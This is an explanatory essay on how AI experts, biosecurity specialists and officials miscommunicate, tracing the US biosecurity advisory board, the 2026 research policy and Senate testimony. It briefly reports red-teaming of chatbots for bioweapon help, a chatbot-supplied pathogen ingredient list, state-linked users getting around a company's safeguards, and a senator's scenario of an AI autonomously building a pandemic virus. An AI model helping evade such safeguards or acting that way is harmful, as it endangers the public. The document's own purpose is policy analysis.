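# How AI and biosecurity experts and senior policymakers communicate, and the institutions meant to help them

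## Why AI and biosecurity experts and senior officials misunderstand each other

Governments take advice from specialists on whether artificial intelligence (AI) makes biological attacks or accidents more likely, and on what to do about it. The advice comes from two fields with little shared history. AI researchers build and test AI systems. Biosecurity specialists work to guard against the deliberate misuse of biological agents, knowledge or equipment, and often also against accidents, which is called biosafety. Both advise senior policymakers, meaning the legislators, ministers, national security advisers and other elected or appointed people who make decisions, not the specialist staff who work for them.

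Two kinds of AI system come up in these conversations. Frontier models are among the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, such as those behind the best-known chatbots. Biological design tools are specialised systems trained on biological data to predict or design proteins, genomes and other biological material. Broadly, specialists worry that frontier models could give unskilled people abilities that experts already have, and that design tools could help experts do things nobody has done before.

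*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of over a hundred national security specialists by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Of those surveyed, 70% thought that AI already adds meaningfully to the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. Such widespread concern gives a minister little to act on. Much of the misunderstanding starts when experts and officials then talk, for at least three reasons: experts use specialist language, frame the problem in terms of a single discipline, and don't know what officials can do.

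### The three groups

AI researchers know how developers train these systems, how the systems score on tests and how easily their safeguards fail, but few have worked in a biology laboratory. People skilled at building AI may also know little about its dangers. The survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that 63% of its AI experts did not know the term "instrumental convergence" (the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources), and 58% did not know "scalable oversight" (the problem of supervising systems that outperform their supervisors). Officials who ask AI researchers for a view may therefore get very different answers depending on whom they ask. Companies and universities reward AI researchers for new systems and results, and their work advances within months.

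Biosecurity specialists know pathogens, laboratories and the history of weapons programmes. They often cannot say in public everything they know, because some of it is an information hazard, meaning true information whose spread could help someone do harm. *What are experts in biosecurity worried about?* (80,000 Hours, 2024) draws on anonymous interviews with more than a dozen specialists, who disagreed on many of the field's main questions. Specialists' grants and projects tend to run for years, and their successes are hard to show because they are attacks that never happen.

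Senior officials know the law, the budget and what their colleagues will accept. Voters, party leaders or a president reward them for visible results and for the absence of disasters. A briefing on AI and biology may get half an hour between unrelated meetings, and many officials lack staff who could explain it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a gap in technical skills in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and other EU countries. It cites a workshop at which British regulators from several industries complained that they had too few technical experts and struggled to recruit more.

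### Jargon and the missing decision

The most troublesome words are ordinary ones, because nobody stops to ask what they mean. The table gives typical uses; individuals vary.

| Word | AI researcher | Biosecurity specialist | Senior official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | The chance that a system causes or assists harm, often judged from test scores | The likelihood of an attack or accident, combined with its consequences | Anything that could hurt the public, or the government, during a term of office |
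| Safety | Keeping an AI system from behaving harmfully | Preventing laboratory accidents | Protecting the public, usually through rules and inspectors |
| Capability | What a system can do in a test | What people can carry out with the skills, materials and equipment they have | What a hostile state or group could do to the country |
| Model | A trained AI system | A laboratory animal that stands in for a patient, or a simulated epidemic | A forecast, or a template for legislation |
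| Biosecurity | Stopping an AI system from helping with biological weapons | Measures against deliberate misuse of biology | In many countries, keeping animal and plant diseases out |

Newer terms are ambiguous too. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that "AI security" can refer either to protecting AI systems from hackers or to the effects of advanced AI on national security. Different officials would normally be responsible for each.

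"Risk" deserves a closer look, because a simple formula shows how people can talk past each other while all using the word correctly. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write it as

Risk = N × P × H

where N is the number of attempted attacks a year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds and H the harm from each success. Tests of AI systems mostly bear on part of P, the part that depends on information. Biosecurity specialists argue about the rest of P, which depends on materials, equipment and tacit knowledge (practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey). An official wants the product. For biology, Anterola and colleagues concluded that the evidence is too thin to calculate one. Even "tacit knowledge" covers a lot of ground: Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*,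 written with four other scientists at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, call it an umbrella term and argue that their profession relies on it too heavily for reassurance.

Now take a sentence that an official might plausibly hear in a briefing. It is invented, but its vocabulary comes from the safety framework of the AI company OpenAI:

"The model gives novices meaningful counterfactual uplift on known threats against a 2021 baseline, so as a precaution we are treating it as High."

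"Uplift" means how much better a person performs a task with AI than with the resources otherwise available, such as the internet. (The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses a related term, "marginal risk", for the risk a new tool creates compared with existing technology.) With that definition the sentence is accurate, and the official still cannot use it. The official needs answers to these questions:

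1. *Who can now do something they could not do before?* Beginners, working with agents that science already knows. The sentence is not about state laboratories or new diseases.
2. *Compared with what?* With the tools of 2021. Someone deciding in 2026 needs a comparison with the search engines and rival AI systems that anyone can use today, since restricting one product achieves little if others give the same help.
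3. *How sure are you?* Less sure than it sounds. When OpenAI applied the High label to its GPT-5 model in 2025, it stated that it had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition.
4. *How much harm could follow, and how likely is it?* The label supplies no figure. Laws in California and New York do use figures: they define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over a billion dollars of damage. The official's lawyers will want to know whether the company means anything like that.
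5. *What do you want me to decide, and by when?* The label sets off extra safeguards inside the company. Whether the government should pay for something, require something or wait is a separate matter, and the sentence is silent on it.

Plain English would fix only some of this, because there is sometimes no definite answer to explain to officials. Google DeepMind bases its biological threshold on the additional harm it expects, while OpenAI bases its threshold on what a novice could do with the model's help, so the two companies could report opposite results for equally capable models. Anthropic wrote of its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons that "it is hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes".

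The way a probability is expressed can also affect how people judge a risk. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* warns that an audience may think a risk is less likely when told that it will not happen 90% of the time than when told that it will happen one time in ten, although the two statements are equivalent.

### Framing by a single discipline

The way an expert defines a problem often determines which solutions an official considers. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, by Bhuvana Sudarshan and Rebecca Hersman (August 2026), argues that assessments of AI and biology have largely dealt with intentional misuse and neglected accidents. An official who hears only about attackers will think of intelligence work, restrictions on access, and synthesis screening, in which sellers of made-to-order DNA or RNA check what customers order and who they are. An official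 who also hears about accidents might ask about a registry of near misses, the terms on which insurers cover laboratories, or rules for when an automated laboratory must stop and wait for a human. Many measures serve both purposes, and Sudarshan and Hersman do not want to replace the first list with the second, but they object that officials are rarely offered the second.

Which attacker people have in mind also affects which policies officials need to hear about. Most of the public argument concerns the unskilled individual with a chatbot, and experts in the Institute for Security and Technology's survey named lower barriers for less-skilled actors and states as AI's chief threat. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases, discovered since the previous December, in which users might have been using its models in ways that could support biological weapons work. According to Bettelheim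 and Owens, the company read these cases as evidence of serious research, with both peaceful and hostile uses, by people linked to "state actors of concern" who regularly got around its controls, and not as a sign of imminent attacks. A model that refuses dangerous questions helps a lot against a lone novice, but refusals matter less against an institute with trained staff and a plausible reason to ask. If that is the danger, officials should hear about identity checks, sanctions and diplomacy.

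*Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) objects to framing AI purely as a threat and argues that the discussion should give at least as much attention to how AI could strengthen biosecurity defences.

People who test language models brief officials on language models because that is what they have evidence about. They can leave out other subjects without acting in bad faith. Officials can't easily notice the omission, because a narrow briefing sounds complete when it is given confidently.

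### What experts miss about politics

Just as often, experts recommend that "the government" do something without knowing which part of it could. In a background paper printed in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute asks whether an AI that can design DNA should count as a munition under export controls, a software product or a public health matter. Each answer puts a different department in charge, with its own powers, budget and legislative overseers. Officials have to settle this first, but many expert recommendations don't mention it.

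Legal authority over a single measure can also be split between branches of government. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on biological and nuclear dangers, notes that the US executive branch has designed a screening system for federally funded science, but that it is up to Congress to extend it to everyone else. Advisers should therefore present the same advice on synthesis screening differently to the White House and to a senator's office. In September 2026, Bettelheim and Owens described the US arrangement for AI companies as voluntary consultation between the companies and federal officials. An adviser who tells one of those officials to "make them test it" may be asking for something the official has no legal power to do.

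Information can also fail to influence anyone because it arrives too early or too late in the life of an issue, as Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) noted in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*. A good finding that misses a legislative session or budget deadline by a week may have to wait a year, and in AI and biosecurity it may be out of date by then. At a discussion that the Federation of American Scientists held in June 2025, one participant remarked that the research then shaping policy had come out in 2024 and had used AI models from 2022.

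Blame is harder to talk about and probably matters more. An official who restricts a line of research angers scientists and companies and can't point to any benefit if no attack follows, while one who does nothing may lose office if there is an attack. Which risk weighs more depends on the official, the next election and what else they are dealing with that week. An expert who ignores these risks will mistake caution for a failure to understand. Hayley Severance, who works on biological policy at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, advises experts to acknowledge to policymakers that overregulation could forfeit large benefits, and to show them safeguards that industry has already tried, so that supporting a rule looks less dangerous to them.

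### Four theories of expert advice

The oldest account of these gaps comes from the social psychologist Nathan Caplan, who in 1979 described researchers and policymakers as "two communities". According to *Do Policy Makers Use Academic Research?*, the theory holds that the two are poorly connected and have different rules, languages and rewards. This describes many of the gaps above well, but it is a weaker guide to action. The same article notes that scholars still disagree about why policymakers use so little of the available research, and that nobody has identified the best remedy. The theory also groups all researchers together, although AI engineers and virologists may understand each other no better than either group understands policymakers.

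Cash and colleagues found that advice must meet three conditions to cross such boundaries. It must have *credibility*, meaning that its audience finds it scientifically plausible and technically adequate. It must have *salience*, meaning that it is relevant to a choice the audience faces. It must also have *legitimacy*, meaning that the audience believes the process behind it was fair and took account of different values and interests. Each audience judges these for itself, so the same report can be credible to a laboratory director but not to a legislator. Advice that lacks any one of the three can fail. For example, countries that had joined the UN's biodiversity convention largely ignored the Global Biodiversity Assessment because its scientists had answered questions that those governments were not asking.

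Meeting one of these conditions can also make another harder to meet. Bringing officials in early helps experts ask relevant questions, but outsiders may then suspect that politics has influenced the science. Keeping officials out protects the work's credibility but makes it less relevant. One of the cases, in south-west Nebraska, shows how people can manage this conflict. Farmers and state managers said what they wanted to know about a shrinking aquifer, such as what a cap on pumping would do. Federal and university scientists built the computer model and kept their own peer review, while a local water manager and a county adviser carried questions and answers between the two groups. Several water districts in Texas had no such go-betweens, and by the late 1990s they were ready to regulate pumping but lacked the information to persuade their constituents.

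*Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), a later version of this work, drew on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*, an article on eruption warnings. That is a respectable base, but the studies the 2002 paper describes concern water, farming, fisheries and weather, and they compare cases rather than run trials. Cash and colleagues also admitted that they had no formula for balancing the three conditions.

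David Guston, a scholar of science policy, gave the name "boundary organisation" to go-betweens like the one in Nebraska. He defined it as a body that works between scientists and policymakers and answers to both. Guston, Clark and colleagues (2000), in *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, list three criteria. First, the body gives people occasions to create things that both sides can use for their own purposes, such as a patent, which a scientist can use to establish priority and a politician to count results. Second, it brings in people from both sides, together with professional mediators. Third, it has separate lines of accountability to each side. The last criterion matters most, because a body that answers to both sides cannot drift far towards either. Their examples include the Health Effects Institute, which the US environmental regulator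 and the car industry fund jointly, and the US Congress's former Office of Technology Assessment. They called it a hypothesis that boundary organisations improve the flow of usable knowledge, and their workshop did not set out to test it.

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), Roger Pielke Jr, a political scientist then at the University of Colorado, describes four roles an individual adviser can take. The opening chapter, *Four idealized roles of science in policy and politics*, illustrates them with a visitor who wants somewhere to eat. A "pure scientist" hands over the government's dietary guidelines. A "science arbiter" answers the visitor's factual questions. An "issue advocate" recommends one restaurant. An "honest broker" sets out the range of places and leaves the choice to the visitor. In AI and biology, an arbiter might tell a minister whether a given model helps novices more than the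 internet does. A broker would lay out synthesis screening, mandatory testing, limits on access and better vaccines, with the costs of each.

Pielke objects to *stealth* advocates, who present a preferred policy as though the science dictated it, but not to open advocates. In a later summary, also called *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, he adds that committees make better honest brokers than individuals, because no individual knows everything relevant or is free of bias. He also argues that experts who expect politicians to learn some science should themselves learn the politics well before they engage.

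### Disagreements that explanation cannot settle

The main objection to the idea that better communication would bring the parties together is that many disagreements people blame on poor communication are really conflicts of interest or values, and the parties understand each other perfectly well.

In his chapter *Values*, Pielke uses a thought experiment to contrast two kinds of decision. When a tornado approaches, everyone wants to survive, so information about its path more or less decides what to do. In a dispute over abortion law, people want different things, and more science will not settle it. Policy on AI and biology involves both kinds. Experts and officials all want to avoid a pandemic, but they differ over how much scientific openness, commercial speed or privacy to give up to reduce a danger that nobody can measure well, and no definition of "uplift" will resolve that disagreement.

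Some of the confusion also benefits particular groups. Anterola and colleagues point out that when nobody can compare or audit companies' thresholds, a company can justify its own pace of release while claiming to keep much the same promises as its competitors. Cash and colleagues observed that people who dislike an assessment's implications will stress the scientific disagreements in it to damage its credibility. A glossary would not stop either practice, although a common measurement with outside auditors might make the first one harder.

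The political scientist Charles Lindblom went further and doubted that neutral advice exists. He thought that all analysis serves some constituency, and that an analyst can at best be a "thoughtful partisan" who admits this and still tries to help solve the common problem. 4S's *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* contrasts this view with Pielke's. Lindblom's view seems too strong for narrow factual questions, such as whether novices with a chatbot outperformed novices without one in a given trial. It is more persuasive when applied to choosing which trial to run or which options a broker should list.

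The objection applies to one popular piece of advice. Severance recommends that industry, academia and security experts bring policymakers the same message, so that officials can act without fear of harming one of them. This saves everyone time when the groups' interests coincide, but when they differ, a joint statement hides a choice that officials should make, and it is advocacy by Pielke's definitions because it narrows the options.

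A rough way to tell a misunderstanding from a real disagreement is to ask whether the dispute would continue if both sides fully understood each other. If a developer and a biosecurity specialist agree on what a test measured and found but still disagree about releasing the model, clearer slides will not help them. The legitimacy of the decision then matters more than clarity, and it depends on who had a say and whether the losing side believes that someone weighed its concerns.

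## The bird flu papers and the US biosecurity advisory board, 2011 to 2026

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) is a committee of outside experts that advises the US government on dual-use research, meaning research that could be used for good or harm. In its best-known dispute, members had all read the same two papers and heard the same briefings by March 2012, but they still split 12 to 6 on one of the papers.

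The board first met in 2005. The US health department (HHS) announced its 24 founding members and told them to consider both national security and the needs of researchers (HHS, 2005).

### Two answers in four months

In 2011 two teams submitted papers on H5N1 influenza, a bird flu that can kill people but does not spread easily among them. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin submitted its paper to *Nature*. Both teams had produced viruses that passed through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the part of HHS that funds medical research, had paid for work in both papers. Its director, Collins (2012), acknowledged this in *NSABB Review of Revised H5N1 Manuscripts*.

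In its first answer, in December 2011, the board advised the journals to publish the conclusions but leave out the methods that someone could misuse. Members thought the main result was important because until then nobody had known whether H5N1 could adapt to spread among mammals. But they feared that the details would let others make such a virus, according to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012).

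In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) held a meeting at which the authors clarified their findings and participants discussed unpublished data. The authors then revised both papers. HHS called the board back on March 29 and 30 for a closed session that included a classified security briefing. This time members voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. They also voted 12 to 6 in favor of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's, after some scientific clarifications.

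The 12 members in the majority did not think the papers described a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air, so they saw little scope for misuse in the near term. The 6 in the minority thought Fouchier's paper did describe such a virus. The two groups also disagreed about the benefits. The majority thought that knowing which changes in the virus mattered could improve the monitoring of flu in animals and the choice of vaccine strains. The minority replied that the virus might evolve differently in nature, that attention to these changes could distract from more important ones, and that existing monitoring could not catch a fast-spreading strain in time anyway. The board published both sides' reasons.

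Flu scientists treated the papers as information about how the virus might change in nature, while people concerned with security asked how a hostile reader could use them. The majority also worried that other countries would see the United States as withholding health information and would cooperate less. Because the security briefing was classified, outsiders cannot tell how strongly security officials pressed their case or whether they agreed among themselves.

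### What the board was not asked

HHS gave the board three tasks in March: assess the papers' potential for misuse, weigh the risks and benefits of communicating the results, and recommend whether and how fully to communicate them. All three concern publication. HHS did not ask whether NIH should have funded the experiments, whether it should fund more of them, or how secure the laboratories needed to be. That left the board little room to act as an honest broker and set out a range of options. Members raised some of these subjects anyway. They observed that no specific guidelines existed for assessing such flu experiments in advance, and that a finished manuscript is a late stage to start considering the risks.

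The board's December advice to withhold the methods made sense only if health officials and researchers who needed them could still get them, but the government had no workable system for sharing them. In March the board called for one and noted that many of the difficulties were legal. Some members may have changed their votes because of the new evidence and others because redaction looked impractical. The published reasons are consistent with both explanations.

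The advice then went to the NIH director and the health secretary, and HHS was to consult the rest of the government before deciding, according to NSABB's press statement (2012). Keiji Fukuda, a senior WHO official, told CIDRAP that he had no comment while the two American officials had not indicated what they would do (*NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*). The secretary accepted the board's recommendations on April 20. Both officials were responsible for the agency that had funded the research, and critics of the system would raise this for years.

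Officials handled the wider questions separately. NIH's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities* dates the government's first policy on overseeing dual-use research to March 29, 2012, the day the board's meeting opened. Flu researchers had voluntarily stopped this kind of H5N1 work. CIDRAP's *NIH panel supports stronger safeguards for H5N1 research* reported that forty of them ended the moratorium about a year later.

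### The rules for federal advisory committees

The board works under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which also covers the President's science council and the panels that review new drugs. The act applies when a federal agency sets up or uses a group for advice and the group includes outsiders. Such a committee must have a written charter and members with a fair balance of views, and its meetings must be open unless an official invokes a specific legal exception.

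Under the board's 2024 charter, printed on NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)* page, the health secretary appoints up to 25 voting members from fields such as virology, law enforcement, ethics and scientific publishing. Members serve as individuals rather than for their employers, and take no part in matters where they have a conflict of interest. Officials from defence, intelligence and other departments attend without a vote. The public gets notice of meetings and can inspect the records, subject to the usual exemptions, such as those for official secrets.

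These rules give outside experts some protection. Officials who dislike a committee's advice cannot easily deny receiving it, and they must follow certain procedures to change the committee. In May 2026 HHS had to withdraw a new charter for its vaccine advisory panel because it had not allowed enough time for public comment, according to Bloomberg Law's *HHS Rescinds Vaccine Panel Charter After Administrative Error* (2026).

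The same rules leave officials in control of the board's work. An NIH employee calls or approves every meeting, approves the agenda and can end the meeting. Under its charter, the board is expected to meet about three times a year, but only "on an as-needed basis", and the charter lapses after two years unless the government renews it. The board's budget was $147,127 a year, plus a fifth of one employee's time, which is little for a board that might want to conduct its own investigations.

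The rules also don't guarantee that members keep their seats. According to Public Citizen, a consumer group, HHS closed 75 advisory committees in 2025, including 49 at NIH. In April 2026 the government removed every member of the National Science Board, as FASEB's *Washington Update* reported, even though Congress had created the board and its members serve staggered six-year terms.

### The dismissals of 2014

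The NSABB did not meet for almost two years after November 2012. Then, on a Sunday night in July 2014, its executive director emailed 11 of its 23 voting members to say the government no longer needed their services. The 11 were the last of the original members. Begley and Morgan, reporting for Reuters, found two who had received no warning. The email came during a series of accidents and lapses involving anthrax, H5N1 and smallpox in government laboratories.

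NIH called it routine rotation. That is plausibly at least part of the reason, since the members had served nine years and the board's current charter limits terms to four. In CIDRAP's *NSABB chief says board's idling due to slow fed policy work*, the board's chair, Samuel Stanley, said the board had been idle mainly because it was waiting for the government to finish a policy on how institutions should oversee risky research.

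The following month Reuters, citing agency documents and seven current and former members, reported that the board had lost responsibilities as well as meetings. Some biosafety experts outside government believed that NIH wanted to stop the board from interfering with research that NIH funded. Four of the dismissed members, including David Relman of Stanford and Michael Osterholm of the University of Minnesota, soon signed a public call for limits on experiments with dangerous flu strains, according to the NZ Herald. This does not prove that NIH removed them for their views, but the rules let the agency idle the board and replace half its members without giving any reason except that their terms had ended.

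The 11 kept their standing as experts but lost their access. The board regained some influence when the government wanted its advice. In October 2014 the Obama administration paused funding for certain gain-of-function experiments, those expected to make influenza and two kinds of coronavirus more transmissible or more harmful. It asked the board how to assess the risks and benefits of such experiments, and the board resumed meeting that month. In 2016 the board proposed a narrower term, "gain-of-function research of concern", for the small share of this work that could produce a pandemic pathogen.

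The board's next big review shows how slow this route can be. Members began discussing wider reforms in January 2020 but put them aside to work on the pandemic (Zimmer and Mueller 2023, *New York Times*). The board finished its proposals in March 2023, according to its NIH page, and a new federal policy followed in May 2024. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had pressed for tighter rules since the bird flu papers, gave the policy an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024).

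The board's last listed meeting took place online on November 21, 2024, and lasted an hour. A White House biodefence official spoke, and NIH gave the board a new assignment on AI. As of September 2026, NIH's page showed no later meeting and no report on the assignment. The page listed five voting members out of a possible 25. The board's charter, filed on April 7, 2024, had reached its two-year limit, and the page showed no renewal. A statute requires the board to exist, so it is probably best described as dormant rather than abolished.

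### The 2025 order and the 2026 policy

On May 5, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, which called for ending federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and suspending it elsewhere. The order gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, working with the national security adviser and the heads of relevant agencies. It did not require OSTP to consult the NSABB or any other outside body.

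The board influenced the order indirectly, through its former chair, Gerald Parker. He joined the White House and led the drafting, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, and resigned in July 2025. Two outside critics of gain-of-function research, Bryce Nickels and Edward Hammond, advised NIH on the replacement policy until they lost their positions that August. Nickels, a geneticist at Rutgers University, said the internal arguments he saw were mostly about how much the public would get to see and whether agencies could bypass the process on national security grounds (Britschgi 2025, *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*). More knowledge of virology would not have answered these questions, which are about values and power.

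The DisInformation Chronicle, a newsletter critical of such research, reported that dozens of officials from health, agriculture, defence, intelligence and law enforcement took part, but that two OSTP employees did the writing and some senior officials probably first saw the draft at a late meeting. This account comes from one newsletter's unnamed sources, although NIH also stated publicly that OSTP led the work with input from agencies. Scientific societies had to write in from outside. In July 2025 the American Society for Microbiology wrote on behalf of 40 organisations to protest against the suspension of dozens of grants under the order (ASM 2025). NIH has consulted far more openly on a separate biosafety policy, holding six regional listening sessions before inviting comments on a draft in August 2026.

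OSTP approved the replacement on July 20, 2026, more than ten months late. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) sorts federally funded work by its likely results instead of relying on a list of pathogens:

- **Dangerous gain-of-function research** gets no federal money. The definition covers work that seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more harmful or harder to treat, and that could seriously damage society.
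- **Potential dangerous gain-of-function research**, which "could potentially" lead to one of those outcomes, needs a review by a new independent body before an agency can fund it.
- **Research abroad** gets no money if it involves countries, institutions or people on a US list of concern. Risky work in other countries with weak oversight needs a separate assessment.

Scientists must classify their own proposals, and their institutions must certify the classification. Violators can lose their current grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years. The policy does not cover most privately funded research, and the government concedes that stopping all of it would require a new law.

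### Arguments for and against the policy

Supporters of the new policy argue that the older system was weak because funding agencies decided which of their own projects deserved extra scrutiny. Britschgi reports that the HHS panel set up in 2017 reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them go ahead unchanged. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH director Bhattacharya (2026) praised the first explicit ban and the independent, "top-down" assessments. The new review body will publish its members' names and an annual report, and may audit up to a quarter of the proposals that scientists classify as harmless. Agencies still screen proposals first and set up the body themselves, so its independence will depend on whom they appoint.

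Most scientific critics accept that some experiments need oversight but object to the new policy's wording. ASM (2026) called the boundary between "dangerous" and "potential" research ambiguous and the penalties high. The complaint is reasonable, because "substantial risk" leads to a ban while "could potentially" leads to a review, and a scientist who guesses wrong may lose years of funding. Lipsitch, who had rated the 2024 policy highly, said in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) that agencies could apply the new one in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive". In the same article, Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, suspected that the policy was meant to discourage infectious disease research in general.

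A 2025 episode suggests that vague definitions can disappoint both supporters and critics of gain-of-function research. NIH suspended 40 projects after being asked to apply the executive order's definition. The scientific societies protested that NIH was stopping valuable work. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers and a leading critic of gain-of-function research, complained that the list contained almost no virology and accused NIH staff of failing to report the most dangerous projects.

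Evidence will not settle the larger argument soon. For *High Risk Research* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, reviewed studies and reports and interviewed eight experts. It found broad agreement that such research can be dangerous, but not on how far it has led directly to vaccines or treatments.

### AI in the policy and the monitoring group

The 2025 order does not mention AI. The 2026 policy covers AI in one paragraph, which treats designing a biological agent differently from making one. If researchers plan to create or modify an agent that they designed on a computer, the ordinary rules apply. The policy does not prohibit purely computational work, including the design of new forms of biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. A university could therefore use federal money to train a biological design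 tool, and the ban would apply only once someone proposed to make one of the tool's dangerous designs in the laboratory.

There is a case for drawing the line there, since a computer file cannot infect anyone and a ban on computational work could easily cover the design of vaccines and medicines, which the administration wants AI to speed up. But people outside the federal grant system can also use a published design or tool. The policy's definition of serious harm to society includes information hazards, so its drafters evidently knew that information alone can be dangerous.

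The policy also promises that OSTP "will convene an interagency group to monitor advancements" where biology and AI meet, including computational research. It gives the group no power to approve, stop or inspect anything, and sets no membership, starting date or duty to report. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* overstates the group's role by describing it as a new oversight body that will review how people use and develop the technology.

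The NSABB's unfinished assignment from 2024 was much more specific. NIH had asked the board for ways to test whether AI models can help with dangerous biological tasks, to check who is using them, and to decide when developers should restrict access to models or datasets. The 2026 policy does not assign these questions to the new group, and it gives the board no role. It lists cybersecurity among the fields that members of the new review body should cover, and allows the body to add others, but does not list AI.

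Outside experts may also find the group harder to reach. A committee made up entirely of federal employees is exempt from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, so it doesn't need a public charter, balanced membership or open meetings. Officials could discuss classified matters more freely in such a group and could still invite specialists to brief them, but outsiders might not learn what the specialists were asked or how they answered. OSTP must review the whole policy by July 2030 and consider new risks from emerging technology. The policy doesn't require the group to report its findings to anyone before then.

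## Demonstrations, testimony and open letters on AI and biological weapons

Experts who do not want to wait for an advisory board can appeal directly to officials through demonstrations, testimony or open letters. AI companies and biosecurity specialists have tried all three since 2023. They got attention quickly, but officials sometimes came away worried about a different danger from the one the experts had described, and the main policy that followed lasted less than 15 months.

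### Test tubes at the White House

In the spring of 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former UN weapons inspector, went to the White House to brief officials on how AI might help an attacker. According to *How to solve AI biosecurity*, an essay on the history of biological weapons, he carried a small black box with a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could have started a pandemic if someone had assembled them correctly, and a chatbot had supplied the recipe.

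His firm, Gryphon Scientific, had been working with AI developers since February. Anthropic had asked the firm to "red-team" its Claude models, which means probing them for dangerous behaviour as an attacker would.

The tubes suggested that a chatbot could give specific advice on what to obtain. They did not show that a beginner could turn the contents into a weapon, or that a search engine would have given worse advice. Some retellings omit these limits. Hiebert wrote in *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What's the Real Risk?* that the "stunt" confirmed that anyone with an internet connection can now conceivably create a weapon of mass destruction. Casagrande himself claimed much less, saying in a statement to senators that December that nobody had yet run an experiment large enough to establish how much the models could help an attacker.

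It is hard to say what the demonstration changed. President Biden signed an order on AI with biological provisions about half a year later, but other people were also raising the alarm. Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity scholar, and her colleagues describe one example in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Apathy and hyperbole cloud the real risks of AI bioweapons*. Undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had used chatbots to explore how someone might obtain a pandemic virus. The exercise had no comparison group using only a search engine, but *Science* reported on it and many other outlets followed. Lentzos and her colleagues think the coverage helped bring the subject to the attention of the most senior policymakers.

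### The Senate hearing of July 2023

On July 25, 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he summarised the company's six-month study with biosecurity experts. He wrote that existing AI systems could fill in some of the harder steps in misusing biology, "but incompletely and unreliably". He saw a substantial risk that, if progress continued, they would fill in all the missing pieces within two to three years unless developers and governments put safeguards in place. He deliberately kept the findings vague, offered senators a private briefing, and said that the officials Anthropic had already briefed all found the results disquieting.

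The next day, Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) added two details that would have helped the senators. The company thought the effects were "likely small today, but growing relatively fast", and it still wanted to measure how much more a model could speed up an attacker than a search engine could.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), shows that the forecast became stronger as people repeated it. In his spoken testimony, Amodei dropped the forecast's condition about safeguards. Answering a question later, he called the biological risks "likely to come in 2 to 3 years", whereas his written testimony had described a substantial risk. Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, had read the written testimony beforehand. He opened the hearing by saying that several witnesses put the most severe biological dangers two years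 away, and that it might be less.

Blumenthal also shifted the warning from people misusing AI, which Amodei had described, to AI acting alone. He said that superhuman AI made him think of a system that could "on its own, develop a pandemic virus", or decide to contaminate Washington's water supply. He told the witnesses that their warning had "really graphic content" and ought to give Congress the impetus to create a new agency. Amodei replied that truly autonomous systems were further off than the biological risks, though perhaps not by much. Officials can address misuse by looking at who gets access to AI and to biological materials, but with an AI system acting alone they have to ask whether anyone can control it.

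The other senators' concerns also competed with biology for attention. Amy Klobuchar asked about fake election material and telephone scams, and Marsha Blackburn about musicians' livelihoods. Josh Hawley asked about Google's stake in Anthropic, chips from Taiwan and badly paid workers in Kenya.

Amodei's requests were also broad. He wanted the government to protect the supply of chips and AI models from adversaries, require safety tests before companies release new models, and fund research on testing. He wanted biological misuse to be among the first things tested for, but he recommended nothing about DNA sellers or laboratories. The only remedy he gave a senator frightened by his warning about biological weapons was therefore general AI regulation. Blumenthal already favoured that, and Congress has still not created the agency he wanted.

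### A closed forum and an executive order

In the autumn of 2023, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held a series of closed meetings, called AI Insight Forums, where senators heard from outside specialists. Casagrande attended the December 6 forum, "Risk, Alignment and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD* (Casagrande, 2023) was far more careful than the forum's title and more informative than a demonstration with a box of test tubes.

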